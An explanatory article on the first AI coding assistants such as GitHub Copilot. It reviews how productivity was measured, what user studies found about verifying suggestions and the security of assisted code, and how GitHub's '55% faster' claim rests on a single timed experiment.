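# Software engineers and the first AI coding assistants: reactions, productivity claims and effects on work

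## What the assistants did and how their effect is measured

An AI coding assistant suggests code or answers coding questions while a person writes software. It is built on a large language model, a program that predicts how a text continues. In 2021 GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where many programmers store and share their code, launched GitHub Copilot, the first assistant to reach a mass market. OpenAI followed with ChatGPT in 2022 and GPT-4 in 2023. The makers claimed large gains in productivity, and developers disagreed about whether the tools helped at all. Some of that disagreement was about the tools themselves, but much of it was about measurement, because an assistant can halve the time one exercise takes and hardly change how much software a company ships.

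### From prompt to suggestion

Copilot's first model was Codex, a general language model that OpenAI trained further on public code from GitHub. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, describe training it on 159 gigabytes of Python files filtered from 54 million public projects. The trained model could take the start of a code file and produce a likely continuation.

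*Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) describes the cycle that each Copilot suggestion went through in August 2022. When the programmer paused while typing, Copilot sent part of the code written so far to the model as the prompt, the text for the model to continue. The editor showed the model's continuation at the cursor in a single muted colour. The programmer could press Tab to accept it, press Escape or keep typing to reject it, or flip through up to three alternatives. After accepting a suggestion, the programmer could change or delete it like any other code.

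In *Grounded Copilot*, Barke, James and Polikarpova (2022) give an example modelled on sessions they watched. A programmer wants to load a file of rules of the form AB => C into his program. He first describes the rules' format in a comment, a line of plain English that has no effect when the program runs. Then he starts a loop over the rules and pauses. Copilot suggests the rest of the line, which splits each rule at the arrow, and he accepts it in a fraction of a second. The comment helped produce this suggestion because the prompt contains both English and code, so a description of the goal makes the matching code a more likely continuation.

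A likely continuation can still be wrong. Chen and colleagues wrote 164 small programming problems, each with automatic tests, and counted a solution as correct only if it passed them. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each, and 70.2% when it had 100 attempts per problem and only one had to pass. Copilot ran a separate production version of the model, so these are not Copilot's own scores. A programmer in the middle of a file wants to see one suggestion, however, and as Chen and colleagues pointed out, autocomplete comes with no tests to pick out a good one, so the programmer has to check it.

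The model also received only a small part of the project's code. GitHub (2023) put the limit at about 6,000 characters, or 150 lines of 40 characters. The first version of Copilot used only the file the programmer was editing. GitHub later added matching passages from other files open in the editor, which raised acceptance of suggestions by a relative 5%. It then added the code after the cursor, which raised acceptance by 10%. Most of a large program still never reached the model, including conventions and helper functions that any colleague would know about.

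### Completion, chat and agents

On 29 June 2021, GitHub gave a limited number of testers access to Copilot, which suggested whole lines or functions as they typed (GitHub, 2021). It made Copilot generally available to individual developers on 21 June 2022 for $10 a month (GitHub, 2022).

ChatGPT was released that November, and developers needed only a free account to use it, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*. It worked on the same principle as completion, with the conversation so far as the prompt, but a developer could now ask for an explanation or describe a fault. One of OpenAI's launch samples (2022) is a debugging session. A user pastes in code that misbehaves, ChatGPT asks for more context, the user adds that an error never surfaces, and ChatGPT attributes the problem to a communication channel that it says the code never closes.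 The pasted code does contain an instruction to close the channel, so the sample illustrates the "plausible-sounding but incorrect" answers that the same page warns about.

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 (Guzman, 2023). The model was more reliable on complicated requests, and its standard version could process about a dozen pages of text at once. OpenAI cautioned that it still made reasoning errors and could introduce security holes into the code it wrote. Eight days after the release, GitHub (2023) announced a chat window inside the editor. Developers using it did not have to copy text back and forth, because the chat tool had direct access to the code on screen and to the error messages. It could explain a passage, write tests or propose a fix. GitHub (2023) made the finished product, Copilot Chat, available to all its users on 29 December, running on GPT-4.

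These tools belong loosely to the GPT-4 era, roughly 2022 to 2024, and coding agents came next. An agent plans a change, edits files and runs tests by itself over many steps, while a person directs and reviews. Yadav (2025), in *GitHub Copilot Unveils a Bold Leap in AI-Powered Code Editing*, reported the preview of Copilot's agent mode in early February 2025, and on 24 February Willison (2025) noted the preview of Claude Code, a similar tool from the AI company Anthropic. According to GitHub, agent mode feeds the model's output back in as input, so the tool can make an edit, pick up the resulting error and try again until it has finished the subtasks. Developers using completion judge a line or a function at a time, but with an agent they may not look closely until a whole change is ready.

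A study's publication date matters less than the date of the tool it tested. An experiment run in 2022 tested Codex-style completion, even if the results were published in 2024, so it provides little evidence about agents.

### Time saved and speed gained

The simplest way to measure an assistant's effect is to give people the same task, some with the tool and some without, and compare how long they take. The resulting percentages are easy to misread.

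If a vendor promises that a tool makes programmers "50% faster", a customer can take this to mean either that a task takes half the time or that programmers produce 50% more per hour. Suppose a programmer takes ten hours to build a login page, and so finishes four in a forty-hour week. If the tool halves the time, each page takes five hours and the programmer finishes eight a week, a 100% gain in output per hour. If the tool raises output per hour by 50%, the programmer finishes six a week, and each page takes six hours and forty minutes, a saving of only a third.

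If a tool saves a fraction *t* of the time a task takes, work becomes 1/(1 − *t*) times as fast. Raising the saving from 80% to 90% therefore doubles the speed, from five times the original to ten times. The formula also applies to slowdowns. If a task takes 20% longer, output per hour falls by about 17%.

The best-known claim of the period was ambiguous in this way. GitHub (2022) advertised that Copilot "helps people code 55% faster", while in the experiment behind the slogan, Copilot users took 55.8% less time. Taking 55.8% less time means working at about 2.3 times the speed, whereas a 55% gain in speed saves only about 35% of the time. The slogan can therefore be read as claiming a smaller effect than the experiment found.

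On any reading, the figure applies only to the timed task, not to the whole job. In *EngThrive*, a paper on how Microsoft measures its own engineering, Houck, Bozarth and colleagues (2026) complain that managers hear "56% faster" and expect 50% more new products. They estimate that an average developer spends only about 15% of the day writing new code, or 25–30% with testing and debugging included. In an eight-hour day, new code takes 72 minutes, so a 56% saving on all of it would free about 40 minutes, or 8% of the day. Even this is generous, because the largest savings come on small, repetitive tasks, which are not the ones that hold up a difficult project.

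Time savings on individual tasks can also overstate the productivity gain from coding agents. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimated that seven technical staff at METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, did their agent-assisted tasks 1.5 to 13 times faster. Its author thought their true productivity gain was substantially lower. One reason to expect this is that people give an agent the tasks that suit it, along with some they would otherwise not have done.

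### What to count outside the laboratory

Companies rarely time their developers' work, so they count what their systems already record, such as commits and pull requests. A commit is one saved set of changes to a program's code. A pull request is a bundle of changes that a developer submits for colleagues to review and merge. Researchers often use both measures because they are easy to count across thousands of people over several years.

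Commit counts are a misleading measure of productivity because they depend on a developer's habits. Someone who saves the same work in ten steps instead of five doubles the count. Commit counts also don't measure quality. *Equal Access, Unequal Gains?* (2026), a study of Copilot among developers with disabilities, measures commits and changed lines but acknowledges that more commits need not mean more productivity if the work has got worse. Lines of code are an even weaker measure once a machine can write them. One interviewee in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) worked at an organisation where AI-generated code went from about four million lines a year to a projected fifteen million a month, a 45-fold increase, and could not say what the extra code was worth in money.

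Pull requests are a somewhat better unit, since the author at least considers the changes ready for review. But they can rise for reasons unrelated to efficiency. Houck and colleagues report that when Microsoft sent its developers home in early 2020, pull requests per developer rose by more than 20% in two months, and 78% of developers said they felt burned out. Forsgren, Storey and colleagues note in *The SPACE of Developer Productivity* that a burst of activity may reflect good tools or long hours spent struggling with bad ones. An assistant that helps one developer submit twice as many pull requests also gives colleagues twice as many to review.

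One could instead count features that reach customers, or measure the time from idea to release, which is the measure of speed that Microsoft's system puts first. These measures come closest to what an employer is paying for, but changes in them are the hardest to attribute to an assistant, because planning, review, approvals and deployment also affect them and whole teams produce features. Neither measure shows whether anyone wanted the feature.

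The remaining method is to ask developers. Forsgren and colleagues recommend doing so alongside other measures, because logs don't record whether a person could concentrate. But a self-reported gain is an estimate, since developers cannot observe how their week would have gone without the tool. Answers also depend on the question. In a survey by METR (2026), the median estimate was a threefold change in speed from AI tools, but only a 1.4- to 2-fold change in the value of the respondent's work, depending on the wording. METR's own staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group, and METR suggests this may be because they had in mind past findings about the gap between perceived and measured gains.

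Vendors also use the acceptance rate, the share of an assistant's displayed suggestions that the developer accepts. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022), by Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, all at GitHub, found a rate of 27% for Copilot. The study also matched usage logs to 2,047 survey responses to see which statistic best tracked how productive people felt. Acceptance rate did so better than measures of whether the accepted code remained unchanged up to ten minutes later. But the correlation was only 0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the variation between people, and productivity was self-reported. Mozannar and colleagues also point out that programmers may accept a suggestion merely to see it with the editor's usual colouring, then check and repair it afterwards, so a suggestion can be logged as a success before the programmer has checked it.

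Forsgren and colleagues conclude that no single number can measure productivity, and advise combining measures from at least three of five areas: satisfaction, performance, activity, communication and efficiency. Few of the experiments on AI assistants come close to this. Two experiments can lead to opposite conclusions about productivity, even when their findings are compatible, because one timed an exercise and the other counted pull requests.

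### Comparing work with and without the tool

Whatever the measure, a researcher also needs to know what would have happened without the assistant. Comparing users with non-users is unreliable because keen and able programmers may adopt a new tool first. A randomised trial avoids this problem by choosing at random which people or tasks get the assistant. The two groups then have about the same mix of skill and enthusiasm, so a large difference in results probably comes from the tool.

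A confidence interval is the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data, by convention at the 95% level. If a small trial finds a time saving of 30% with an interval from 5% to 50%, the tool very likely helps, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. If the interval runs from a 50% saving to a 10% loss, the trial has not settled whether the tool works, though headline writers tend to treat such a result as proof that it doesn't.

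Randomisation does not correct for people declining to take part. In an experiment that METR (2026) began in August 2025, developers had to do some of their tasks without AI, and a growing number declined to participate on those terms. If the developers who gain most from the tools are the ones who refuse to work without them, the trial leaves them out. METR judged that its estimate of the speed-up was probably too low as a result.

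When randomisation isn't possible, economists often use difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time among adopters with the change among those who have not yet adopted. Suppose one team gets Copilot in March and goes from 10 pull requests a week to 14, while a similar team without it goes from 10 to 12. The estimated effect of Copilot is two extra pull requests a week, and the first team's other two are attributed to factors that affected both teams. This assumes that both teams' output would have changed by the same amount without Copilot. If the first team got Copilot because it had a big deadline in April, the estimate also includes the effect of the rush before the deadline.

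## How developers worked with Copilot's suggestions, 2021–2022

In the first studies of people using Copilot, researchers gave about twenty programmers short exercises, recorded their screens and asked them what they were doing. That was too few people to establish the size of any productivity gain, but the recordings show how the programmers spent their time, which company logs mostly don't. Copilot produced code in seconds, and the programmers then spent much of the session deciding whether to keep it.

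### A clear preference but no clear time saving

Vaithilingam, Zhang and Glassman (2022), in *Expectation vs. Experience*, recruited 24 people, nearly all of them students, through mailing lists at two universities. Each wrote one short Python program with Copilot and a different one with Intellisense, the editor's ordinary completion feature, which lists valid next words. The easiest task was to delete two columns from a data file, the middle one to collect every link on a web page, and the hardest to draw a chart of shampoo sales to a detailed specification. Participants had 20 minutes per task and could search the web whichever tool they were using.

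Participants who finished took 9 minutes 18 seconds on average with Copilot and 10 minutes 23 seconds with Intellisense. If the tools made no difference, a gap at least that large would turn up about half the time (p = 0.53). Five people failed to finish with Copilot and two with Intellisense, which could also be chance. The average times leave out these failures. If each unfinished session counts as the full 20 minutes, Copilot's lead shrinks from about a minute to less than 15 seconds. Twenty-four people are too few to rule out a substantial speedup, and the timed experiment behind GitHub's "55% faster" slogan did find one on a different task.

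Even so, 19 of the 24 preferred Copilot. They rated its code 6.16 out of 7 for helpfulness, against 4.45 for Intellisense. Novelty alone doesn't explain this, because users of an earlier plug-in that turned English descriptions into code were lukewarm about it, and it had also saved no measurable time. Participants liked that Copilot gave them something to start from and spared them a web search. For four of them, it wrote almost the whole program at once.

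Participants had trouble when Copilot's code was wrong. Twelve said its code was hard to understand or change. One got a complete function that partly failed, and did not know how to debug it because several parts were unclear. The participant discarded the function and started again.

Another participant was collecting links from a web page, and Copilot suggested a regular expression, a pattern for matching text. Writing a pattern that reliably finds links is very hard, and a library that reads the page's structure works better. The participant stuck with Copilot's approach and was still repairing the pattern when the 20 minutes ran out. Faulty suggestions led to three of the five failures with Copilot. In each case the participant had noticed the error but underestimated how long it would take to fix.

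Code copied from a web forum is also unfamiliar, but it usually comes with an explanation and, as one participant pointed out, other people's corrections, neither of which Copilot provided. Vaithilingam and colleagues also counted eight instances of over-reliance. In one, a participant accepted code without being sure what it did and planned to work it out later.

### Acceleration and exploration

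Barke and colleagues wanted to describe how people use Copilot, so they did not compare it with another tool or examine whether it saved time. They watched 20 programmers, 15 from universities and 5 from industry, work for 20 to 40 minutes each while talking through what they were doing. From the recordings, they concluded that people used Copilot in two ways, which they called acceleration and exploration.

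In acceleration, the programmer already knows what to write and uses Copilot to save typing. One participant, who was building a chat program, wanted to send a message to a connected user. The participant typed `client_conn.se` and immediately accepted Copilot's completion, `client_conn.send_message()`. Another time, the same participant accepted a call to `handshake()`, checked and found that no such function existed, and changed the name to `do_dh_handshake()`. The fix was quick and didn't interrupt the work because the participant knew what the line was supposed to do.

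Programmers in this mode check a suggestion by glancing at it for the function names and loops they expect. This works for a line or two, but longer suggestions are a nuisance because programmers have to stop and read code they did not ask for. One participant rejected a 16-line suggestion after four seconds with "Oh God, no." Three participants had switched Copilot off before the study began, all citing distracting suggestions as a reason.

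In exploration, the programmer does not know how to proceed and uses Copilot to find an approach. Barke and colleagues illustrate this with Emily, a character based on their sessions. Emily knows Python and wants to draw a histogram, but she has never used the language's main library for drawing charts. She writes a comment describing the chart and opens a side pane in which Copilot lists up to ten alternatives. The first three all call the same plotting function, so she decides that Copilot has interpreted her comment correctly. She copies the part she likes best, runs the program and looks at the chart. By the end she has her histogram and has learned a little about the library.

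Like several participants, Emily took repetition among the alternatives as a sign that the code was right. This check is weaker than it looks, because all the alternatives come from the same model and prompt and can share a mistake. Running the program is a better check, especially for a chart, where many faults are visible.

Even after running the program, a person may not know what is wrong. An undergraduate in the study accepted code that opened a file for reading only, and the program failed when it tried to write to the file. The student did not find the cause, spent a long time adding an unrelated operation, and never completed the task. People who are exploring rely on Copilot because the subject is unfamiliar, which also makes its mistakes harder for them to find. Another participant said they would rather make an error themselves than have Copilot make it, because they would at least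 understand their own code. Later experiments tested this kind of understanding directly.

Across 20 sessions, participants spent 248.6 minutes exploring with Copilot and 104.7 minutes accelerating. The ratio is a poor guide to ordinary work, because Barke and colleagues designed some tasks to make people use unfamiliar libraries. People who used the programming language professionally spent more of their time accelerating, as did those who had used Copilot before. In one task, a participant who saw the solution early accelerated for 15.8 minutes and explored for 3.4. An experiment's result may therefore depend heavily on how well the participants already know the material. Many of the students in Vaithilingam and colleagues' study were probably exploring, and two of the failures with Copilot came from inexperience with a library or with the editor's debugging features.

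### How long the checking took

Mozannar and colleagues measured the work that suggestions create. They gave 21 programmers at Microsoft a coding task of up to 20 minutes with Copilot switched on. Right afterwards, each programmer watched a recording of their session, split into short segments wherever a suggestion appeared or they acted on one. They labelled each segment with one of twelve activities, such as writing new code, looking up documentation or thinking about a suggestion, which produced 3,137 labelled segments in total.

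Mozannar and colleagues found that programmers spent 22.4% of the average session verifying suggestions, more than on any other activity, and 14% writing new code. Tasks that programmers did only because they were using Copilot took up 51.5% of the session in total. These were verifying its suggestions, waiting for them, writing prompts, editing accepted code, and accepting code with the intention of checking it later.

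Nobody in the study did the tasks without Copilot, so the figures can't show how much typing, searching and thinking the new activities replaced, and they aren't evidence that Copilot doubled the work. Seventeen of the 21 participants agreed that Copilot had helped them finish faster, though they had no comparison either. Eleven had never used Copilot before, and the new activities may take less time with practice. The share of time spent on them also varied a great deal between people, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points around the mean of 22.4%.

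The labels revealed the time programmers spent checking suggestions after accepting them. Copilot's logs missed this time because they show how long a suggestion was on screen before the programmer accepted it. Sometimes programmers had little choice but to put off checking. In one example, Copilot writes part of a program line by line, and one line calls a function named `cost` that does not exist yet. The programmer can't judge that line until Copilot has suggested the function, so they accept the line and carry on.

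Programmers spent an average of 3.25 seconds checking suggestions before accepting them in this way, or 15.21 seconds when later checking is included. A few long checks pull that average up, but the median also rose, from 2.0 to 6.5 seconds. Programmers sometimes went back to suggestions they had already checked before accepting, and including that time raised the average for those suggestions from 3.96 to 7.03 seconds.

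### What the acceptance rate leaves out

Programmers later edited 53% of the suggestions they had accepted without checking properly, but only 18% of those they had checked first. The acceptance rate does not reflect this difference because it counts every accepted suggestion equally.

Suppose two developers each see 100 suggestions and accept 30. The first checks before accepting and later edits about 5 of the 30, leaving 25 usable as written. The second puts off checking and edits about 16, leaving 14. Both have a 30% acceptance rate, but at the average times above, the second spends about seven and a half minutes checking, roughly twice the first's three and a half.

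The example assumes that the 53% would hold for any developer who puts off checking, but Mozannar and colleagues counted only 61 segments in which someone did so. People may also put off checking mainly when a suggestion is visibly unfinished and would need editing anyway. And a suggestion that needs one change can still save a lot of typing.

Mozannar and colleagues recommended counting the accepted suggestions that are still in the program after some time, such as ten minutes. But in a survey by Ziegler and colleagues, such measures had matched developers' perceived productivity less closely than acceptance alone. Ziegler's team had emailed 17,420 users of the free preview in early 2022, and about 12% sent usable replies. Respondents rated their agreement with twelve statements, including "I am more productive when using GitHub Copilot", and the researchers averaged the ratings into a single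 score.

The two findings are compatible. GitHub's *Research* (2022), a summary of the survey for a general audience, reported that developers did not much mind reworking a suggestion if it gave them a suitable starting point. The students in Vaithilingam and colleagues' experiment said much the same. A suggestion that someone accepts and then rewrites is not counted in a survival measure, but it may still have helped them get unstuck.

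The survey measured only how developers felt, though, and most of those students preferred Copilot even though it had not measurably saved them time. Someone who accepts a lot of code and repairs it the following week could have both a high acceptance rate and a high survey score. Checking whether the code was still there after ten minutes would not reveal this problem either, since faulty code can easily last that long. The acceptance rate is probably best understood as a measure of how welcome the suggestions are.

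The acceptance rate also changes for reasons unrelated to the assistant's value. Ziegler and colleagues found higher rates for JavaScript and Python than for TypeScript, so a company's rate could rise just because more of its teams were writing Python. The researchers recommended using the rate only for coarse monitoring.

Other studies relied more heavily on acceptance rates. *Sea Change in Software Development* (2023), an economic analysis of Copilot, showed acceptance rates rising over several months. Citing the link between acceptance rates and survey answers, it called its results "strong evidence" of a large effect on productivity. But a rising rate could mean that the suggestions had improved, that users had learned when to ask for them, or that users had become less careful. *Experience with GitHub Copilot for Developer Productivity at Zoominfo* (Bakal, Dasdan and colleagues, 2025)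 still used acceptance rate as a main measure in its evaluation of the tool at a company with more than 400 developers. It reported acceptance rates of 33% for suggestions and 20% for lines of code, and a satisfaction score of 72%. None of these figures measures how much more software the developers finished. The lower rate for lines would fit Barke and colleagues' observation that programmers tend to dismiss long suggestions.

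### Whether assisted code was less secure

The careful checking described above may not catch security flaws, because a program can do everything its author wanted and still let an attacker in. Two experiments compared the security of code people wrote with and without an assistant, and reached different conclusions.

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 33 participants to use an AI assistant and 14 to work without one. About 85% were students and the rest were professionals. Everyone had up to two hours for six short tasks and could search the web. The researchers later dropped one task because its wording was too vague. The assistant ran on a version of Codex and sat in a separate panel, where participants typed a request and could copy the answer into their program. The table shows the share of participants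 whose answers the researchers classed as fully secure.

| Task | With the assistant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a message (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one permitted folder only (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a student to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Turn a number into text with commas (C) | 21% | 14% |

In the database task, the function had to store a student's name and age. The obvious method is to paste the name into the text of a database command. This works for ordinary names, but it lets an attacker enter a "name" that contains another command, which the database will then run. This attack is called SQL injection. The safe method is to send the name separately from the command, so that the database treats it only as data. The assistant often pasted the two together, and 36% of the people using it submitted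 code with this vulnerability, compared with 7% of those working without it.

People with the assistant were also more confident, on average rating their answers as more secure than the other group did on every task. Among those whose encryption code was insecure, assistant users rated its security 3.5 on average, against 2.0 for people without the assistant. Participants with secure answers trusted the assistant less. On the folder task, their average trust was 1.5, compared with 4.0 among those with insecure answers.

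Only 14 people worked without the assistant, so each accounts for 7 percentage points in the right-hand column. Differences in particular mistakes, such as the SQL vulnerability, were statistically significant. But when Perry and colleagues pooled the tasks and adjusted for programming experience, student status and whether people had taken a security class, the overall difference just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056). The experiment is decent evidence that an assistant can lead inexperienced people into specific errors, but weaker evidence about security in general.

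Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022), in *Lost at C*, found hardly any difference in security flaws between code written with an AI assistant and code written without one. They gave students two weeks to write eleven functions for a shopping-list program, such as adding an item or saving the list to a file. The students worked in C, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand and mistakes can easily open security holes. Half got an assistant that, like Copilot, suggested code at the cursor, and half got none. Of the 105 people who signed up, 58 produced code that the researchers could analyse, 29 in each group. Three of the researchers read all of it for security flaws without knowing which group had written it.

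Assisted students had slightly fewer severe flaws per line of code. In functions that passed the tests, the average was 22% lower, but with so few people that could be chance. Sandoval and colleagues therefore used a method from medical trials to test a more modest claim, that the assistant did not raise the rate of severe flaws by more than 10%. They could rule out a larger increase for functions that compiled, meaning that the computer could translate them into a runnable program (p = 0.04), but narrowly could not for functions that also passed the tests (p = 0.06).

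Later authors sometimes misreport this result. Klemmer, Horstmann and colleagues (2024) write in *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* that the assistant caused only 10% more security bugs, but 10% was the tolerance Sandoval and colleagues had chosen in advance, not an increase they measured.

Assisted students produced 204 functions that compiled, with 451 severe flaws, while unassisted students produced 139, with 290. The rates were similar, at 2.2 and 2.1 flaws per function. If an assistant helps people write more code of the same quality, the total number of flaws rises, although in a group this small the extra output could be due to chance.

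Sandoval and colleagues also traced where the assisted group's flaws came from. The students had typed 60% of the code and 63% of the flaws, so the suggestions were about as risky as their own work. One common mistake the assistant repeated was to store the memory address of an item's name instead of a copy of the name, which leaves the list pointing at the wrong data if the program later reuses that memory. Once this mistake was in the file, the assistant tended to suggest it again, as one would expect of a model that continues the text it is given. One student saw the mistake in 69 suggestions and accepted five of them.

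### Why the results may differ

The two experiments' results conflict less than their main conclusions do, because Perry and colleagues also found no clear harm from the assistant in their one C task. C is hard to write safely, and the unassisted students in Sandoval and colleagues' experiment already averaged two severe flaws per function, so the assistant had less room to make the code worse.

In Perry and colleagues' other tasks, by contrast, the insecure answer looked complete, and avoiding it took one particular piece of knowledge. In the folder task, the assistant's code often checked only that a file's path began with the name of the permitted folder, but a path can begin that way and still lead somewhere else. Some participants already knew this, and others learned it from the web. Perry and colleagues suggest that people with the assistant may have missed the warning because the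 assistant replaced some of their web searches, which were slower but more useful here.

How people received the code may also matter. Perry and colleagues' participants could request a whole solution and paste it in. In Sandoval and colleagues' experiment, suggestions were at most about 250 characters long, and students fitted them into a program they were building over two weeks, with tests they could run as they went. Model quality is a less likely explanation, because the participants who did worse had the more capable model. But the two experiments differed in tasks, time, interface and scoring, and with 47 and 58 participants respectively, neither could separate these influences.

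Researchers gave Copilot programming tasks with a security risk and found that 36.5% of its suggestions were insecure. Klemmer and colleagues describe a 2023 replication by other researchers, in which the share for a newer version of Copilot was 27.3%. No programmers took part in either test, so the results can't show how many of the insecure suggestions a programmer would have accepted.

Klemmer and colleagues' own interviews are more reassuring than Perry and colleagues' experiment. Between July 2023 and March 2024, they interviewed 27 software professionals with an average of almost 15 years in the industry. The interviewees generally distrusted AI suggestions but used them for security-critical work, and said they checked them much as they would check a colleague's code. They may well be more careful than students. But the researchers recruited only people who dealt with security at least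 some of the time, and did not test how many flaws the checks caught.

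## The claim that Copilot makes developers 55.8% faster, 2022–2023

GitHub's "55% faster" slogan comes from one experiment with one exercise. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues timed freelance programmers in the five weeks before Copilot went on general sale. They assigned the tool at random and found a large effect, which is good evidence that Copilot could save time. But the exercise was small and unusually well suited to the tool, and GitHub soon began quoting the result as a fact about coding in general.

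### One exercise and twelve tests

Peng and colleagues recruited freelancers through the hiring site Upwork between 15 May and 20 June 2022. They asked for experience with JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages. Of the 95 people who took the job, 45 got Copilot and a one-minute introductory video, and 50 worked without it. Both groups could search the web. Those who finished had been coding for six years on average, and most lived in India or Pakistan.

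The exercise was to write an HTTP server, the program that sends web pages to browsers. The instructions called for only a "toy" version that did not use a network. It received a request as text, such as one for the file `index.html`, and had to return the correct reply as text. If the file existed, the reply contained it. If not, the reply was the error code 404. Two other codes covered malformed requests and requests of the wrong type.

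Each participant received a private copy of starter code, with twelve automatic tests that they could read but not change. Timing started when the copy was created and stopped at the first submission that passed all twelve tests.

These instructions were a comment at the top of a code file, so anyone who wrote their server below it automatically gave Copilot a complete specification as part of the prompt. In ordinary work, the programmer has to work out the requirements and write that comment. Codex's training data also probably included many small web servers, and the new code did not have to fit into a large existing program.

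### How firm the 55.8% is

Participants who finished took 71.17 minutes on average with Copilot and 160.89 minutes without it. The difference of 89.72 minutes is 55.8% of the average time without Copilot.

The confidence interval runs from 21% to 89%. At the low end, Copilot would save about 34 of the 161 minutes, making people 1.3 times as fast. At the high end, it would save 143 minutes, making them nine times as fast. Copilot almost certainly helped with this exercise (p = 0.0017), but the size of the effect is far less certain than the precise figure of 55.8% suggests.

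Four participants took more than 300 minutes, all of them without Copilot. Peng and colleagues report that the result is robust to excluding these four. However, excluding them lowers the average time without Copilot to at most 143 minutes, which reduces the saving to at most about 50%.

The averages also exclude everyone who didn't finish, 10 of the 45 people with Copilot and 15 of the 50 without. The difference in completion rates could easily be due to chance, but the exclusions could bias the comparison of times in either direction. If Copilot helped some slow programmers finish who would otherwise have given up, their long times made the benefit look smaller. If people gave up because Copilot had misled them, the average omits its worst sessions and overstates the benefit. If everyone who dropped out had needed five hours, the averages would be 122 and 203 minutes, and the saving would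 fall to 40%, which is still large.

Five people in the Copilot group had not completed the sign-up and started without the tool. Peng and colleagues don't mention removing them from the comparison. If they stayed in, the measured effect is probably slightly smaller than Copilot's true effect. Keeping them would still be the right choice, because removing people after random assignment can make the groups less alike.

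Participants earned $160 if they finished within 30 minutes, and the amount fell in steps to $20 if they took more than 150 minutes. Their median income was between $10,000 and $19,000 a year, so the $140 difference was roughly half a week's income. Both groups had the same pay scale, so it did not directly favour Copilot. But it rewarded participants for passing the tests as quickly as possible, whereas employed programmers also have to write code that colleagues can maintain.

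The pay scale may also have lengthened the slowest times. After 150 minutes, participants could not earn more by hurrying, and the clock kept running during breaks. The average time without Copilot was over 150 minutes. Participants also knew what was being tested, because the instructions began by welcoming them to "the GitHub Copilot study", so some of those who did not get the tool may have tried less hard.

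Nobody assessed the code beyond running the twelve tests. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that Copilot could improve quality by suggesting better code than the programmer would write, or reduce it if the programmer paid less attention. The server had to hand out files from one folder, and the instructions don't mention the risk that a careless version could accept a path leading outside it, a serious flaw that was also possible in Perry and colleagues' folder task.

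Three of the four authors worked for Copilot's seller or its parent company. Kalliamvakou and Cihon were at GitHub, and Peng was at Microsoft, which owns GitHub. Demirer was at MIT. These ties are no reason to doubt the recorded times, and the four acknowledged that the benefit might differ between tasks and programming languages and that they had not studied people collaborating on large projects. An employer's interest matters more in the choice of exercise, which can greatly affect the result. Vaithilingam and colleagues, for example, had found no clear time saving on short Python tasks.

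### Whether less experienced developers gained more

Peng and colleagues also reported that less experienced programmers benefited more, and suggested that Copilot could help people move into software careers. Their table relating the time saved to eight characteristics of the participants supports this only weakly. The saving was 8.2 minutes smaller with each additional year of coding experience, but the p-value was 0.063, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to about 17 minutes per year, so experience may have made a large difference or none.

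Two other characteristics passed the threshold. People who coded for more hours a day saved more time (p = 0.017), as did those aged 25 to 44 (p = 0.030). But testing eight unrelated characteristics gives about a one-in-three chance of finding at least one such result by luck. A common correction lowers the threshold to about 0.006, and none of the eight passes it. The participants were also not beginners, so the results are weak evidence about people changing careers. Peng and colleagues made their suggestion conditional on later studies finding the same pattern.

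The 2023 paper *Sea Change in Software Development* ranked Copilot users by their GitHub activity before they adopted the tool. The least active fifth accepted 31.9% of suggestions and the most active fifth 26.2%. The paper treated the higher acceptance rate as a greater productivity benefit for less experienced developers, but they may also accept more suggestions because they are worse at spotting mistakes.

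The consultancy McKinsey tested AI tools on more than 40 of its own developers. *Unleashing developer productivity with generative AI* (Deniz, Gnanasambandam and colleagues, 2023) reports that developers with less than a year of experience sometimes took 7 to 10% longer with the tools. Researchers later ran larger trials inside companies.

### What participants thought they had gained

After the exercise, the Copilot users, who had worked with the tool for an hour or more, estimated how much it had raised their productivity. Those who had worked without it watched a one-minute demonstration and estimated how much it would have helped. Both groups' estimates averaged 35%.

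Peng and colleagues call the participants' guess of 35% an underestimate, because developers with Copilot took 55.8% less time on average. But participants may have meant 35% more output per hour, which is equivalent to taking 26% less time. If so, their guess was even further below the measured average.

The participants may still have estimated the average effect correctly. Savings of 26% and 35% both fall within the experiment's confidence interval of 21% to 89%, so we cannot conclude from the data that they underestimated it. In a later trial by METR, experienced developers overestimated their gain.

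Peng and colleagues asked participants for the highest monthly price at which they would still want to hear about Copilot's release. The average was $27.25 among those who had used Copilot and $16.91 among those who had not, a statistically significant difference. Using Copilot seems to have made people value it more, even though it didn't raise their estimate of the productivity gain.

### From result to slogan

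GitHub announced the result in September 2022, before the paper appeared. Its post gave both average times, both completion rates and the confidence interval, and promised further analysis that might cover code quality. The post also said the company had designed its tests around typical tasks from a developer's day, which overstates how typical it is to write a toy server with no network.

The same post presented the survey of more than 2,000 Copilot users that Ziegler's team had run earlier that year. More than 90% agreed that Copilot helped them complete tasks faster, 87% that it saved them mental effort on repetitive tasks, and 73% that it helped them stay in the flow. Between 60% and 75% said they felt more fulfilled in their job, less frustrated when coding or better able to focus on satisfying work.

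These gains are self-reported and come from a favourable sample. The respondents had joined a free preview, agreed to receive messages from GitHub and chosen to reply. Ziegler and colleagues found that respondents accepted slightly more suggestions than Copilot users as a whole. All twelve survey statements described a benefit, such as "I learn from the suggestions GitHub Copilot shows me", and people tend to agree with statements in surveys. Ziegler and colleagues warned that perceived productivity is not necessarily actual productivity.

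GitHub presented the timed experiment as a check on whether the speed that users perceived was real. It was only a partial check, because the survey respondents were describing their everyday programming, while the experiment timed different people on one exercise.

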